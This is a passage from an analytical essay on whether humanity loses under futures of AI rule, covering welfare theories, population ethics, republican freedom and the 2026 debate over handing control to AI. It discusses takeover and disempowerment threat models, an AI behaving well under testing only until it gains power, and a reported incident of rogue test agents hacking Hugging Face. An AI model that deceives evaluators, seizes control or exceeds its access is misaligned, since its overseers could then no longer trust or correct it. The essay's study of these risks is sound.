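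He also suggests why AI systems might spare something for people even if most of these systems weren't aligned. Being kind to a weaker species could show other AI systems that they were trustworthy partners. They might also be curious about biological life or respect humans as the origin of their civilization. A single AI system could support billions of uploads as a hobby.

The most memorable reply uses Earth's share of sunlight to argue that slightly wanting to do something isn't always enough to make someone do it. Earth catches about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose almost no energy. But the same fraction of a $200 billion fortune is about $90, and a billionaire won't give you $90 just because you ask.

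Nesov answers that billions of people and causes could ask a billionaire for $90, and nobody could afford to pay them all, whereas humanity is a single conspicuous case that an AI could preserve with little of its resources. This is a good answer to the billionaire example, but people have also wiped out species that they could have saved with little effort. One of Nesov's commenters cites the treatment of indigenous peoples as a similar case. Others reply that people do spend money on endangered species, and that a similar share of an AI's resources would be enough for humans.

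A more serious objection is that AI would want Earth's resources first. A billionth of the universe is no help to people if the machines convert their farmland into power plants and data centers before leaving for the stars. Sparing Earth would delay the AI's expansion, but that might not matter much to a patient AI. If it started a ten-billion-year project ten years late, it would also lose only a billionth of the project. But if an impatient AI valued each year's results 10% less than the previous year's, the same delay would reduce the project's value to it by about 65%. Slight goodwill would therefore be enough to save people from the patient AI, but probably not from the impatient one.

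Nesov accepts that an AI might preserve humanity in whatever way took the fewest resources, which could mean digitizing everyone and restoring them when it was more convenient. One commenter points out that people wouldn't get to choose what "existence" meant, and that it might amount to storage space for brain scans. Keeping a few thousand people in a reserve would also take few resources. The argument that preservation takes few resources is therefore much stronger for a remnant of humanity than for ten billion people on Earth.

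Competition could remove even this small allowance. If many AI systems were fighting over every resource, those that gave some away would grow more slowly, and the others would eventually replace them. Millidge concedes that intense competition would slowly squeeze people out. He doubts it would be that intense, because AI systems could coordinate much better than people, copy themselves without the mutations that drive evolution, and defend whole star systems against distant rivals. If one AI controlled everything, it would face no competition, but people would get nothing unless it cared about them, and no other AI could help them.

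### Which route has the most evidence

Falling births are the route with by far the most evidence. Demographers have measured fertility below the replacement rate in most of the world's large countries, and if it stays there, the population will eventually become much smaller. The evidence that AI would speed this up is weak and comes mainly from studies of unemployment and smartphones. Better evidence, on remote work, suggests that AI could also raise births. This is also the slowest route and the least likely to end in extinction, because it would take centuries in which no large group of people started having more children.

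There is moderate evidence that AI could outbid people for what they need. Horses and the victims of the Bengal famine lost access to food or land without a general shortage, and standard economics explains how this can happen. Extending this to everyone requires further assumptions that have no precedent, above all that human owners lose their property and that no government or AI steps in to feed people. Being outbid could therefore more plausibly kill many poor people than eliminate everyone, including the rich.

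Of the three possible causes, a decision by AI systems to remove people has the least evidence for or against it. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so both sides rely on analogies with horses, octopuses and billionaires, and on guesses about what goals training will give AI. But such a decision is the only one of the three that could remove everyone quickly, including people with property and large families.

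## Losing measured by quality of life

We can't distinguish C from D by counting people, so the obvious alternative is to measure how well they live. By this measure, humanity loses if people live worse than they do now, or worse than they could have lived. These two standards can conflict, since a future in which people live better than they do now but worse than they could have is a loss only by the second. Neither standard defines what makes one life better than another.

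Matthew Barnett complained that Leonard Dung's word "disempowerment" covers both outcomes like C and outcomes like D. He was commenting on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (Leong, 2024), a forum post about Dung's paper. He worried that Dung could show that some outcome in this range was coming, and readers would assume it was a terrible one.

Dung's paper defines humanity as permanently disempowered if it can never again determine its own future, as chimpanzees can't determine theirs today. That definition is based on control, so C counts as disempowerment however well people live there. Barnett instead judges outcomes by quality of life, so he considers a tiny share of income bad only if it makes people's lives worse.

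### How people could get richer on 1% of income

The effect on average income follows from a short formula:

change in average human income = growth in output × human share of income ÷ growth in population

People receive all the world's income today. If the economy grew a thousandfold, the human share fell to 1% and the population stayed the same, average income would rise tenfold. It would fall below today's level only if the human share dropped below 0.1%.

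A group can lose relative power without living worse. David Duvenaud told Wiblin that the English aristocracy owned all the land and had all the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum drew a more hopeful lesson from the same history, that individual aristocrats didn't necessarily live worse as their class declined. They can both be right, since Duvenaud is talking about shares and the commenter about living standards. But the aristocrats lost ground to people who ate the same food and also wanted it to be cheap, an interest AI systems wouldn't share because they don't eat.

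Average income could also rise tenfold while most people became poorer. If the richest 1% received 95% of all human income, the other 99% would have only about half of today's average. Something like this could easily happen. Davidson expects only a small fraction of people to own much capital, and Barnett argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) that wages may not be enough to live on.

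*GAGI* (2026) proposes monitoring the effects of AI with an inequality-adjusted index of income per person. It notes that productivity in high-income economies has grown 14 percentage points more than real wages since 1999. The index uses the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 if everyone has the same income to nearly 1 if one person has everything. Amartya Sen proposed a simple adjustment of this kind, multiplying average income by one minus the Gini coefficient. In the example, the coefficient is 0.94, so an average income ten times today's gives a score of 0.6, while an equal society with today's average income would score 1.

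A tax of just over 5% on the richest 1% could fix this by bringing everyone else up to today's average. This would require a government that still wanted to collect the tax and could make the owners pay.

Prices matter as much as income. Suppose people now spend half their income on food and housing and half on everything else. If AI makes everything else ten times cheaper but bids up the price of food and housing twentyfold, the things people buy today will cost just over ten times as much, so even a tenfold income wouldn't quite pay for them.

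### What makes a life good

Even a reliable measure of income would be only a rough guide to quality of life. *The philosophy of wellbeing* (Happier Lives Institute, 2025) describes wealth as valuable only as a means to something else, and well-being as what ultimately makes a life go well. It sorts theories of well-being into hedonism, desire theories and objective lists. Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed another approach, based on what people are able to do. D can count as losing under any of these approaches, but whether C does depends on which one is used.

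For a hedonist, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain, so C is a win if its people enjoy themselves. They probably could. Beren Millidge observes in *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025) that the typical person has almost no influence on the course of history and is reasonably happy anyway, thanks to work, friends, family and hobbies. People in C might lose their work, but they would still have friends, family and hobbies.

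If pleasure is the only measure of quality of life, AI could improve it in unappealing ways. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give you whatever experiences you liked for the rest of your life while you believed they were real. Many people would refuse it, yet a hedonist has to accept that they would be better off in a sufficiently pleasant machine. *Well-Being*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a stranger example. On the simplest kind of hedonism, an oyster that felt very slight pleasure for long enough would have a better life than a person with eighty fulfilling years. The entry still warns against dismissing hedonism too quickly. Hedonists can reply that people who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it, so a distaste for the machine may itself help people get more pleasure.

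Desire theories avoid this problem, because someone who wants to write a great novel doesn't get what they want by hallucinating that they wrote one. On these theories, C is good for people who want a comfortable private life and worse for people who want a say in how society develops. But satisfying more desires isn't always an improvement. Derek Parfit imagined having an endless free supply of a drug that gives no pleasure but makes you crave another dose every morning. You would satisfy a strong desire every day, but you would still have no reason to start taking it. An AI company that taught people to want whatever it supplied could likewise satisfy more of their desires without improving their lives.

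People in C might also not know what they were missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an orphan who grew up in a monastery and chooses to remain a monk because he can't imagine life outside as a cook or gardener. People whose families have lived under AI rule for generations might be content for the same reason. Nussbaum, discussing Sen's work, warns that unjust conditions often shape what people want. One remedy is to ask what they would want if fully informed, but that is hard to find out if AI supplies most of their information.

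Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) points out that delegating choices to AI breaks this link, because the chooser is no longer the one whose welfare is at stake. A person's full shopping basket in C might reflect an AI's judgment rather than anything the person wanted. The paper therefore defines welfare to include autonomy as well as consumption.

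An objective list contains things, such as friendship and knowledge, that are good for people whether or not they bring pleasure or satisfy desires. C could provide plenty of both. Some philosophers add autonomy, meaning living your own life in an informed and reflective way. People who decide nothing important about society could still choose their partners, beliefs and pastimes, so C would fail only if the list required public autonomy as well as private. Critics call such lists elitist because they can count something as good for a person who neither wants nor enjoys it. A hybrid theory counts an item only if the person also wants or enjoys it, so the judgment of C would again depend on its residents' attitudes.

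Sen and Nussbaum judge quality of life by what each person is able to do and be. In Sen's example, a starving person and a fasting person both go without food, but only the fasting person could choose to eat. Nussbaum's *Creating Capabilities* (2011) lists ten capabilities that a decent society must secure for everyone up to some threshold, including health, play, emotional attachment and control over one's environment. C could do very well on most of them, but it fails on control, which includes taking part effectively in the political choices that govern one's life. The list also includes the right to seek work on equal terms with others, which would be worthless if nobody could find a job.

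In Nussbaum's view, a nation can't make up for such a failure by providing more of another capability or by handing out money. She argues that if people are well nourished but don't get to plan their own health and diet, "they are being taken care of the way we take care of infants." Her comparison fairly describes what critics dislike about C.

Nussbaum's list sets a minimum for justice, though, and she doesn't use it to rank whole societies. Sen does compare quality of life across societies, but he uses neither a threshold nor a fixed list. Billions of people already live under governments they can't influence, and many of them are also poor. C could therefore fall short of Nussbaum's minimum and still give most people more capabilities than they have now.

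### Adding up lives

Comparing whole futures also requires a way to combine many lives into one judgment. Suppose that every life has a score, with 0 for a life no better than no life at all, 50 for a typical life today and 90 for an excellent one. Suppose also that everyone within a future is equally well off and that the keepers in B are kind. The scores below are invented.

| Future | People alive | Score of each life | Total score |
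|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 8.2 billion | 50 | 410 billion |
| B | 5,000 | 90 | 450,000 |
| C | 10 billion | 90 | 900 billion |
| D | 10 billion | 10 | 100 billion |
| E, at first | 8.2 billion | 90 | 738 billion |
| E, after the last death | 0 | – | 0 |

Ranking by average quality of life puts B and C equal, although C contains two million times as many good lives. If life in the reserve were slightly better, B would rank higher. The philosopher Philip Kitcher notes in *Parfit's Puzzle* that an average could even favor a world of one or two people. Parfit's example was a disease that sterilizes nearly everyone, with just enough antidote for France. The French are then slightly worse off, but still better off than the rest of the world was, so the average rises. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook, suggests that almost everyone would prefer today's world of eight billion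 to a single person with a slightly better life.

Adding up the scores avoids that result and puts C far ahead of B, but it can favor D if D is crowded enough. At 10 points each, more than 90 billion poor people would outscore the ten billion in C. By the same arithmetic, enough lives barely worth living would outweigh any number of excellent ones, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Someone who measured success this way could call mass poverty a win. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit treats quality as the amount of whatever makes life worth living "per life lived", so by that definition a total measures the number of lives as well as their quality.

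Scoring a population by its worst-off person detects a mixture of C and D better than averaging does. If 100 million of C's ten billion people lived as badly as people do in D, the average would fall only from 90 to 89.2, but the worst-off person's score would fall from 90 to 10. However, this score doesn't depend on how many people are badly off, so one miserable person among ten billion would be enough to rank C below the reserve.

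How E scores on average quality of life depends on whose lives are included. Among people alive at the time, the average is 90 until the last of them dies, after which there is no average. If the average instead covers everyone who has ever lived, and 100 billion earlier people had a score of 20, the last generation raises it to about 25. Another 100 billion good lives would have raised it to about 56, so E is a serious loss by this measure. Parfit objected that, by this measure, whether it is good to have a child depends partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

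A person-affecting measure counts only benefits and harms to particular people. In the narrow version that Parfit (2017) discusses, an act can't be wrong if it is worse for no one. He notes that this implies it wouldn't be worse if there were no people. In E, everyone now alive gains 40 points and nobody loses any, so there is nothing wrong with a last generation by this measure. Whether B counts as a loss depends on what happened earlier. If AI killed billions of people to create the reserve, it harmed them enormously, but if the population dwindled because people chose to have few children, perhaps nobody was harmed.

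The same measure is hard to apply to D. AGI would change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a century or so mostly different people would exist. People born into D couldn't complain that they would have been better off in C, because in C they would never have been born. As long as their lives were slightly better than nothing, D wouldn't be worse for any of them. Parfit dropped the requirement that the people be the same. On his principle, if equally many people will live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live are worse off than the others would have been. D is therefore worse than C, but the principle doesn't apply to B or E, where the numbers of people differ.

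All these calculations leave out AI systems. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) concludes that the verdict can depend on whether AI systems' consumption counts as waste or as the welfare of a successor.

### Better than what?

With these scores, C is 40 points better than today, but it would fall 110 points short of the best attainable life if that life scored 200. People who agree on every fact about C may still disagree about whether it is a win or a loss if they compare it with different baselines.

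Vladimir Nesov compares outcomes with what people could have had. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he expects that AI may let people live as well as a small amount of resources allows. He still counts this as a loss, because the limit on resources would keep people from ever growing to match the strongest AI systems and, in the very distant future, would shorten their lives. Taken literally, though, the best attainable life is too demanding a standard, because F would also be a loss unless the people in charge made no mistakes. The standard is also hard to apply, because nobody knows how good the best attainable life is.

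Comparing C with today is too lenient, particularly if C arrives late. If average income would have grown by 2% a year without AGI, it would have risen tenfold in 117 years. A tenfold gain by 2046 would be extraordinary, because ordinary growth would have raised incomes by only about half. The same gain by 2143 would leave people no richer than if they had never built AGI, and they would also have lost control.

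The most useful baseline is therefore probably the life people would have had on another path realistically open to them, such as slower AI development. This comparison requires guesswork, but it can show that people gave up something valuable without counting every imperfect future as a loss.

### Whether the good life would last

C may also be a good life that somebody can take away. Nussbaum describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who had left an abusive husband and depended on a loan from her brothers. The loan gave her opportunities, but her brothers could have called it in or turned her out of the house at any time. A later loan from a women's organization gave her security, because she could repay it as long as she worked. The philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit argue that people need capabilities they can count on, which they call "capability security". People in C would be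 in much the same position as Vasanti when she depended on her brothers, and if their work had no value, they couldn't escape it as she did.

It is less clear that insecurity makes a life worse if nothing ever goes wrong. In *The Contribution of Security to Well-Being* (2019), Jonathan Herington imagines three women who lead outwardly identical lives from age 30 to 40 and then die in a car accident. Ava knows she has a heart defect with a 30% chance of killing her each year. Bao has the same defect, but a laboratory mistakenly tells her she is healthy. Carol is healthy. Ava and Bao are very lucky to reach 40, since the chance of surviving ten years with the defect is under 3%.

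Herington argues that feeling secure can make your life better, and so can believing you are secure, because that belief lets you make reasonable plans. He denies that the actual risk makes any direct difference, so in his view Bao's life was as good as Carol's. By the same reasoning, people in C who wrongly believed they were safe would lose nothing as long as the harm they risked never happened. Wolff and de-Shalit disagree, at least about what a government owes people. Nussbaum explains that tricking people into feeling secure doesn't count as providing security in Wolff and de-Shalit's sense.

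That disagreement matters less when people choose a future than when they look back on one. Herington accepts that there is strong reason to prefer Carol's life before the outcome is known. If AI had a 1% chance of withdrawing its support each year, it would have a 63% chance of doing so within a century. Anyone deciding whether to accept C should count the bad years that could follow, whatever they think about Bao. Herington also sets aside risks that one agent imposes on another, because these may wrong a person without harming them. The risk in C is of that kind, so C also raises the question of whether self-government matters apart from welfare.

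The good life could also end without anyone deciding to end it. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Millidge argues that people who own shares in existing companies will miss most new growth, since nobody can invest in every start-up. Their share of the economy would then keep shrinking. If it shrinks by 15% a year while the economy grows by 20%, average human income still rises by 2% a year. Suppose income reaches ten times today's level, and growth then slows to 10% while the share keeps shrinking at the same rate. Income would fall by 6.5% a year and return to today's level in about 34 years. A child born at the peak would be born into C. By the time the child turned 80, average income would be less than a twentieth of today's.

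## Whether a good life without control is a loss

Suppose instead that C lasts, so that ten billion people and their descendants live very well while AI makes every important decision. If this is still a loss, the reason must be that people no longer govern themselves.

### How little most people decide already

Beren Millidge argued in November 2025 that losing control might make little difference to most people, because they have almost none now. If someone quits an ordinary job, a similar person replaces them. Most people buy too little to affect prices. Their votes almost never change an election result, and the politicians they help elect may ignore every promise. Booms and busts that nobody fully understands help determine whether they can afford a home. Even their influence on their children is moderate, and it fades with each generation.

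In his account, powerful people control only a little more than ordinary people. A politician can't hold back technological change, and a tech billionaire has little influence over culture. Governments seem unable to raise birth rates however much they want to. Values have also changed greatly over the past few centuries, although nobody planned it.

Millidge therefore asks why a typical person should care whether the bankers, officials and scientists who shape their life are human. He thinks even moderately aligned AI might govern substantially better than human governments, which often neglect the typical person. He accepts that gradual disempowerment would be very bad for "humanity" considered as a single agent, but hardly anyone experiences life from that point of view.

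### What people can do together

People can decide things together even when each individual has little influence. If a candidate wins an election by five million votes, the voters chose the winner, though no single vote changed the result. If most citizens of a democracy came to want a different government, they would usually get one. But in C, even if all ten billion people wanted a different policy, nothing would change unless AI agreed.

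Collective decisions have also had large effects. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the layer is now recovering. Governments' failure to raise birth rates is a poor example of human powerlessness, because what they have failed to do is override the choices millions of people make for themselves.

A very small influence can still be worth something. Suppose a voter has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate would make each of 300 million people $100 better off. The vote is then worth $3,000 to the country on average, whereas in C it would be worth nothing.

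Swiss women couldn't vote in national elections until 1971. In 1985, with women voting, the Swiss approved by 55% to 45% a new marriage law that ended the husband's legal position as head of the family. This counts against Millidge's reasoning, which implies that the women gained almost nothing from the vote because they already lived in one of the richest and most peaceful countries in the world and each got only one vote among millions.

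Replacing the people in charge with AI could also matter to people who never influenced them. A human official has to live under the same laws as everyone else and can refuse an order. This is part of what Kulveit and colleagues call implicit control, and people benefit from it without doing anything.

Millidge is probably right about daily experience, though. Many people in C would go to dinner with friends, raise children and complain about decisions made far away, much as they do now. This is a good reason to doubt that C would feel like a catastrophe, but people can lose something without feeling it.

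### Freedom under a kind master

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) that this would be a disaster even if the owners were kind. He relies on the republican theory of freedom developed by Philip Pettit. Republican theorists reject the more familiar view that you are free as long as nobody stops you from doing what you want, because it implies that a slave whose master happens never to give an order is free.

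Sparrow's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People are free only if nobody dominates them.
2. Someone dominates you if they can interfere arbitrarily in your choices, whether or not they ever do.
3. Interference is arbitrary unless something forces the more powerful party to respect your interests as you see them.
4. A superintelligent AI could interfere in human choices, and people would have no way of stopping it.
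5. People living with such an AI would therefore be unfree, however well it treated them.

One objection is that a friendly AI would interfere only for people's own good. Sparrow replies that such an AI would still be a dictator, because power is compatible with freedom only if the people subject to it can challenge its use and, if necessary, resist it.

Sparrow sees some merit in the idea that people could make the decisions and AI could only carry them out, but he doesn't think it is enough for rulers to listen to reasons. He thinks citizens must also be able to stop a government that doesn't convince them, by overthrowing it as a last resort. Much of the literature on superintelligence assumes that nobody could stop a superintelligent AI.

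A harder case is an AI guaranteed never to want to harm people, which Sparrow admits pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He answers that people would still be at its mercy, because it could harm them if it wanted to. For people to be free, the AI would have to be *unable* to act against their interests, and he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. A fixed motive would also be dangerous if the AI's fixed idea of people's interests were wrong. His doubts about whether the guarantee is possible are more convincing than his claim that people would be unfree if they had it, because it is hard to say what they would lose, apart from status, if the AI never wanted to harm anyone.

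The theory may also count too many people as unfree. In most democracies the army could seize power, so if the mere ability to interfere makes people unfree, the citizens of those countries already are. A republican can reply that thousands of soldiers would have to cooperate in a coup and many would refuse. That is a good reply, but it makes domination a matter of degree. C would then be much less free than today's democracies, but not their opposite.

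In future F, people govern and AI serves them, but if the AI is superintelligent and could disobey, they depend on its goodwill just as people in C do. Sparrow could accept this, since he concludes that concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence. His argument favors F over C only if people in F can actually stop the AI.

Whether people in C are dominated also depends on whether anyone is in charge. Republican philosophers usually hold that only an agent can dominate somebody, so a storm or a recession can ruin a person's life without making them unfree in the republican sense. If C's decisions emerged from millions of AI systems trading with one another, with none in charge, people would be powerless, but perhaps nobody would dominate them.

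Pettit has a more practical way of detecting domination, the "eyeball test". Free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects that people living under AI would try to please it, as dogs and cats please their owners to get food, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about its reaction. He compares this to the position of many women and employees who have had to anticipate a powerful person's moods. If he is right, people in C wouldn't really be living well. But after several generations of kind treatment, they might fear the AI no more than most people now fear their country's army.

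### Control as insurance and control for its own sake

People may want control because it protects them from mistreatment, or because they value governing themselves. If good treatment were perfectly guaranteed, they would no longer need it for protection, so anything they still missed about having control would be something they valued for its own sake.

English history shows how insurance works. *The Enlightened Absolutists* recounts that the Crown often broke the terms of its loans before 1688, which made lenders wary and credit expensive. After the revolution of 1688–89, major changes to taxes or loan terms needed Parliament's consent, and Parliament could credibly threaten to remove a king. Lenders could then trust the Crown without trusting the king's character. James Madison applied similar logic to the US Constitution, writing that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary."

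A well-meaning AI might also want people to be able to trust it and offer to accept limits on its power. But the English arrangement worked because Parliament could enforce it. If an AI could remove its own limits whenever it liked, people would still have to rely on its character.

The invented scores for quality of life can show how much the insurance is worth. Life in C scores 90 and life in D scores 10. Suppose that life in F scores 75, because people who govern themselves make more mistakes than AI would. Let *p* be the chance that AI rule turns out like D instead of C, and let *v* be the number of points that self-government is worth for its own sake. AI rule is then the better choice if

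90 − 80*p* > 75 + *v*

| Value of self-government for its own sake | AI rule is better if the risk of D is below |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 19% |
| 5 points | 13% |
| 10 points | 6% |
| 15 points or more | Never |

Somebody who wants control only as insurance should therefore accept AI rule once it is safe enough, but somebody who gives self-government 15 points or more should refuse it even with a perfect guarantee. They could argue for years about whether AI is safe without noticing that they disagree about how much self-government matters in itself.

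The table treats human rule as safe, which is optimistic. If F had a 10% chance of ending up like D, the 19% in the first row would rise to 27%. The length of AI rule also matters, because even a small annual risk adds up over centuries.

It's harder to say why control would be worth anything for its own sake. One reason is that people want to do things themselves, not only receive the results, and even an excellent result can leave the person who asked for it with little to be proud of. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, the essayist Jack Despain Zhou (2026) describes a friend who asked an AI to improve a computer-assisted speed record for finishing the game Pokémon Blue. The friend had never tried to set a record in that game, and after a couple of days of prompting he had a new world record. Zhou says this gave him the same feeling as reading proposals to let a godlike AI arrange the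 world.

Most people seem to dislike futures like C. *Rule by AI* (Koenfucius, 2026) mentions a recent poll in which a large majority rejected a blissful life as well-kept pets, with AI doing nearly all the work and making nearly all the decisions. The poll doesn't show how much they value control for its own sake. Some may have wanted control as insurance against being abandoned by their owners, and others may simply have disliked the word "pets".

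### Room to grow

Vladimir Nesov judges the future by whether people are free to grow without a permanent limit on what they can become. On this view, being weaker than AI for a time isn't necessarily a loss. Children have little power, but we don't call childhood a disaster, because children grow up. People might likewise catch up with AI over thousands or millions of years if they could enhance their minds and get enough resources.

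Receiving under 1% of all income wouldn't immediately stop people in C from growing, because the economy might also be growing. But the matter and energy within reach are finite, so a fixed share eventually becomes a limit. Suppose people hold 0.9% of all resources forever. If a thousand equally large AI systems hold the rest, each has about 0.1%, and people who pooled everything could create a mind with about nine times the resources of any of them. If one AI holds the rest, no human or group of humans could come close to matching its resources.

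People's lack of control in C is an obstacle too, as well as resources. They decide nothing important, and how powerful a human mind may become is surely important, so AI would decide whether to set a ceiling. Even if it set none at first, it could set one later. C therefore meets Nesov's standard only if AI never chooses to set a ceiling, and fails if the standard requires that people have a right to grow without one.

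Millidge observes that hardly anyone today wants to become a superintelligence or control a galaxy, which is a reason to care less about a permanent ceiling. But the ceiling would also apply to people born in a million years, who may want very different things.

A stronger objection is that unlimited growth could be dangerous. One person who grew into a superintelligence could dominate everyone else, so even the people who govern F might restrict such growth. Nesov's standard is more plausible if it allows restrictions that people can later revise and rules out only those they can never escape.

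### The 2026 dispute over handover

People could also enter C on purpose. Handover means deliberately giving an AI judged to be benevolent the authority to direct humanity's future, and support for this is often called "handoverism". Scott Alexander defended it in October 2026 in *Against Against Handover* on Astral Codex Ten. According to Michael Parekh's *'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?* (2026), Alexander distinguishes handoverism from successionism, though critics tend to lump the two together. Supporters of handover still put human interests first, but think that aligned AI in control may serve those interests best.

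Alexander describes five versions, called Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. A night-watchman state does little more than protect people from violence, theft and fraud, so the Night Watchman version would presumably leave most decisions to people. "God" is much closer to C. If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied it was fully aligned, Alexander would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. He suggests telling it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

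The pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, gives three reasons to hand most high-stakes decisions to AI. Developers could make AI more virtuous than people, since evolution shaped people without regard for morality. Superintelligent AI would be better at hard problems, such as dividing resources in space without a ruinous contest for them. It could also respond to threats that develop too fast for people to handle.

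The scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo wrote *Handing over humanity* (2026) in November, three weeks after moving to San Francisco. Someone building AI at a leading company had told her that he didn't prefer rule by a hopefully benevolent AI but saw no other option once superintelligence existed. To her, this supposed utopia looks more like a dystopia. She estimates that 30–40% of people in AI safety outside the big companies hold some version of his view, and that the share is larger among people in core roles at those companies. Her estimate is an impression from conversations, and it seems to combine people who want a handover with people who are resigned to one.

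Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, argues against resignation to rule by machines. In a lecture described in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that the AI industry has come to accept such rule because people think it's inevitable, not because they think it's good. He published a version of the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus*, which he presents as his own view and not necessarily OpenAI's. Ball argues that people who thought machine rule was inevitable five or ten years ago would have expected today's AI to cause far more unemployment than it has. This is a fair criticism of their forecasts, but not of their expectations for more capable AI. Ball also concedes that we may have to abandon many basic principles of liberalism if autonomous AI companies begin to outcompete human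 ones.

Some of the dispute is about who favors handover. In late November, Axios reported that executives at rival companies were criticizing a view they considered common inside Anthropic, that humanity should give up some decisions to superintelligent AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied that he or the company supports handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer such support from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with everything Amodei has said in public.

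Mowshowitz thinks that most AI companies know people don't want a handover, but have no better plan. He thinks every alternative he has seen is worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence at all. One of those alternatives comes from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to keep control by using aligned AI to monitor other AI and keeping misaligned AI too weak to endanger the world. That would require a cap on the speed of AI progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

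If Mowshowitz is right, comparing C with F may be less useful than comparing a deliberate handover with an accidental loss of control. A handover could be the best option available after somebody builds superintelligence, and the prospect of having to make one could still be a good reason not to build it.

### Who would have to agree

Alexander's proposal depends on people determining "to our own satisfaction" that an AI is aligned, so it matters who "we" are. The staff of one company might be satisfied long before anybody else. Teslo can't see what role the consent of most of humanity would have, or what democracy would mean afterwards.

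Bentham's Bulldog compares handing control to AI with representative democracy, in which people already give power to somebody else. But voters consent to a representative for only a few years and can then change their minds. A permanent handover would also bind everyone born later, who can't consent to it even if everyone alive today does.

Bentham's Bulldog also suggests that control could pass to AI through ordinary politics, by giving political rights to AI systems that have minds. If ten billion humans shared one electorate with a trillion digital minds, humans would have about 1% of the votes, and AI would make most decisions without anyone suspending democracy. Denying those minds a vote could disenfranchise far more individuals than a handover would. This is a serious argument if the minds exist and have interests of their own. But anyone who could copy digital minds could manufacture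 voters, so people would need to agree on rules about copying before an election could be fair.

A compromise in the same essay would leave nearby resources to humans and let AI direct the distant parts of space. People could keep control of the matters they care about most. If they could enforce that boundary, the result on Earth would be much closer to F than to C.

### Whether people could take power back

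Consent would matter less if people could undo a handover that went badly. The AI Futures Project tries to preserve that ability in *AI 2040*, a scenario it calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They verify each other's compliance, spend years working on alignment, spread the power that comes from AI widely and try to keep each step reversible. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project thinks people can't prevent superintelligence altogether but can slow it down enough to be ready.

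In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander calls the plan a wish list and a positive vision, while Teslo treats it as the most concrete account of handover. Both descriptions can be right, since a careful delay may end in a handover. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, even with the delay. By 2040 people might still have the legal right to reverse course but much less of the leverage that comes from being needed.

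A fixed term of office is another possible safeguard. An AI government could hold power for, say, 20 years, after which people would vote on whether to renew it. The vote would protect them only if the AI would leave when it lost or they could force it to. They would also still need to know how to run the country after AI had done it for 20 years.

Bentham's Bulldog also wants to avoid lock-in, but in a different sense, meaning that the AI should remain willing to change its values as it reflects on new arguments. That would help if the AI began with a moral mistake, but it wouldn't help people who thought the AI had reflected its way into one. For instance, the blogger doubts that humans in charge would create the huge population of barely worthwhile lives in Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, even if they learned that they ought to. Bentham's Bulldog sees this as a reason to hand control to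 the AI, while many people would see it as a reason to keep a veto.

### How anyone could verify benevolence

Teslo also asks how people could tell whether an AI was benevolent. Bentham's Bulldog proposes checking whether the AI is consistently friendly in important situations where it could misbehave, or using interpretability, the study of an AI's internal workings, to find out what motivates it. AI should also prove itself on smaller decisions, such as running a company, and then advise people on larger ones before it makes them alone.

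These are sensible tests, but good behavior is limited evidence. If an AI passes *N* independent tests without failing, then by a standard rule of thumb, its failure rate is below about 3/*N* with 95% confidence. After passing 1,000 tests in a row, it could still fail 0.3% of the time, which would mean 30 wrong decisions a year if it made 10,000 high-stakes decisions annually.

Even this calculation assumes that the AI behaves the same way in tests as it would in power. An AI that wanted power would have a strong reason to behave well until people gave it up. No trial can fully reproduce the situation after a permanent handover, because during a trial people can still take their power back. Interpretability could help, since it doesn't rely on the AI's behavior, but researchers would have to recognize a hidden motive in a mind more capable than their own.

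Bentham's Bulldog finds AI models nicer, friendlier and more reflective than people. But politeness in conversation is weak evidence of how a system would use power, and developers still can't reliably control what they build. The Harvard Crimson reports that hundreds of rogue OpenAI test agents hacked into parts of the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

Verifying an AI's values is even harder if the AI is willing to change them. If developers confirm that its values are good today and it then spends a century revising them, the original test results no longer apply. Developers could prevent this by making the values unchangeable, but then any error in them would be permanent. People could avoid both problems by retesting the AI every few years, but only if they could still remove it when it failed.

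## Winning and losing measured by the value of the whole future

A century of AI rule would be brief compared with the billions of years that intelligent life might last. Long-run value includes all of that time and every place that people or their successors could go. By this measure, C could be nearly as great a loss as extinction, even if its ten billion people were happy and didn't mind AI governing them.

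### How a comfortable future can be an existential catastrophe

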